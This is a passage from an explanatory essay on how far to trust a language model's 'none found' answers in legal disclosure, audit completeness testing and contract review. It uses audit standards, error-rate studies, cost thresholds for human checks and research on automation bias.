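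In disclosure, a missed mention can also reveal confidential legal advice. Lawyers remove documents containing such advice before handing the rest over. If a model overlooks the advice in an email, the email goes to the other side, and a court might not order its return. If the model wrongly reports that a document contains legal advice, the other side is denied a document it was entitled to see. Both errors can do serious harm unless a person checks the model's answers before the documents are handed over.

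### Completeness in an audit

Auditors call the implicit claims in a company's accounts "assertions". They include existence, which means that the debts and assets in the accounts are real, and completeness, which means that nothing is missing from them. An auditor can test existence by picking an entry and looking for the invoice behind it. Testing completeness means starting outside the accounts, because a missing debt has no entry to pick.

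ISA 500, the audit evidence standard in the International Standards on Auditing, which many countries use, says that testing recorded unpaid bills is not a relevant way to look for unrecorded ones. The auditor should look at sources such as payments made after the year's end, suppliers' statements and deliveries without a matching invoice. A model that searches only the ledger for missing debts has the same problem, however well it reads. It needs the suppliers' statements, much as a model checking a clinical note for omissions needs the transcript.

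Other standards limit what an auditor may conclude from finding nothing. Under ISA 330, an auditor who tests the figures and finds no misstatement may not treat that as evidence that the company's controls work. Under ISA 505, when a letter asks a customer or supplier to reply only if they disagree with a balance, silence is less persuasive evidence than a reply, because the recipient may never have read the letter. An auditor may rely on silence alone only under strict conditions, including a low risk of misstatement and an expectation that very few recipients will disagree.

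When an auditor asks a model whether any of 400 contracts contains a guarantee and the model answers "none found", it may have read every page or only a few extracts. A record showing that it read every page would make the answer stronger evidence about those 400 contracts, but not about any contract missing from the folder.

A model may receive only a small part of the file it is asked about. In *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?*, Spörer (2026) asked twenty models 2,967 questions about 495 annual reports and gave each model the five extracts that a search program judged closest to the question. The reports averaged about 168,000 tokens and the extracts about 5,000, or 3% of the text. Missing or incomplete extracts accounted for 48.9% of the failures. If a model in such a system replies that a report doesn't disclose a guarantee, the reply is based only on the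 extracts, not the whole report.

Excluding cases where the search failed, the rate of unsupported claims ranged from 0.08% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 13.0% for Mistral 3. This doesn't contradict the estimate that Gemini confirmed 48% of the absent clauses in CUAD, because the two studies measured different things. Spörer asked for items that nearly every annual report contains, such as revenue and cash flow, so the models rarely had an absent item to confirm. A model can also make a false confirmation without inventing any text, by quoting a near-match. Gemini probably did mostly this on the contracts, since Liu and colleagues told it to return only sentences from the text, though they didn't count how many of the wrong answers were real passages.

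Regulators have begun to ask firms for evidence about their tools. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audit and a review of how six large firms approve automated tools. The review found that the firms didn't formally measure how the tools affected audit quality. For absence claims, a firm would measure this with an elusion test, by checking a sample of the documents in which the tool found nothing.

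### Setting a threshold for each error

A reviewer can choose thresholds by comparing the cost of a check with the loss it might prevent. If q is the probability that the clause is present, L is the loss from missing it and r is the cost of the check, then the check is worth making when

q × L > r

Suppose that missing a clause would cost a client as much as 100 hours of the lawyer's time. If reading one passage takes a minute, the model should show any passage with more than about a 0.02% chance of being the clause. Tekin's 300 pieces of text per contract show the risk of applying such a low threshold literally, since nobody reads the three-hundredth passage as carefully as the first.

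Rereading the whole agreement takes two hours and missing the clause would lose 100, so rereading is worthwhile only if the chance that the clause is there exceeds 2%. In the earlier example, the model has a 70% hit rate and a 5% false-confirmation rate. After it answers "no", there is about a 1% chance that the agreement contains a most-favoured-nation clause and an 8% chance that it contains a non-compete. The lawyer should therefore accept the "no" for the most-favoured-nation clause and reread the agreement for the non-compete. If missing the most-favoured-nation clause would lose 300 hours instead of 100, the lawyer should reread for that too.

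A quicker, intermediate check is to read the passages that the model considered and rejected. If this takes five minutes and would reveal half of the missed clauses, it is worth doing whenever the chance of a miss is above about 0.2%, which it is for both clauses.

If nobody will read the quotations, however, let F be the client's loss from relying on a false confirmation. The system should then report a clause only when q is above F / (F + L), which is 50% when the two losses are equal. The same model on the same contracts may need a threshold of 50% when its answers go into a database and one far below 1% when a lawyer reads every passage.

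Yadav and Gurugubelli built a system that sets different standards for adding a clause to its findings and for removing one. Several copies of a model debate whether each clause is in the contract. The system adds a clause that the first reading missed only if the debate ends in agreement and a separate search of the contract confirms the clause. It can't remove a clause that the search confirms. On 120 contracts, the system reduced false confirmations by 45%. This design suits a database that nobody checks, but a lawyer who reads every quotation would gain more from a system that made clauses easy to add and hard to remove.

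### Whether anyone checks a "no"

All these calculations assume that people make the checks that are worth making, but research on automation gives reason to doubt that they do. In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight, some with an automated aid that was usually right. People with the aid missed events that it failed to point out, and overall they did worse at the monitoring task than people without it. They also followed some of its recommendations even when other instruments showed that those recommendations were wrong.

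Missing an event because the aid didn't flag it is much like accepting a model's "no". The setting was very different from a law firm, though, and a lawyer has more time than someone monitoring flight instruments. A lawyer also has less information, because the instruments displayed the missed events, while a clause on page 31 is visible only to someone who turns to that page.

A firm can measure how often its reviewers catch a model's misses by planting a few. It would take agreements that contain a clause, label them "none found", mix them into the ordinary work, and count the share that reviewers catch. If the model misses 10% of the clauses and the reviewers catch half of those, the firm misses 5%. If the reviewers never check the "none found" answers, the firm misses the full 10%, however carefully they read the quotations the model provides when it does find a clause.
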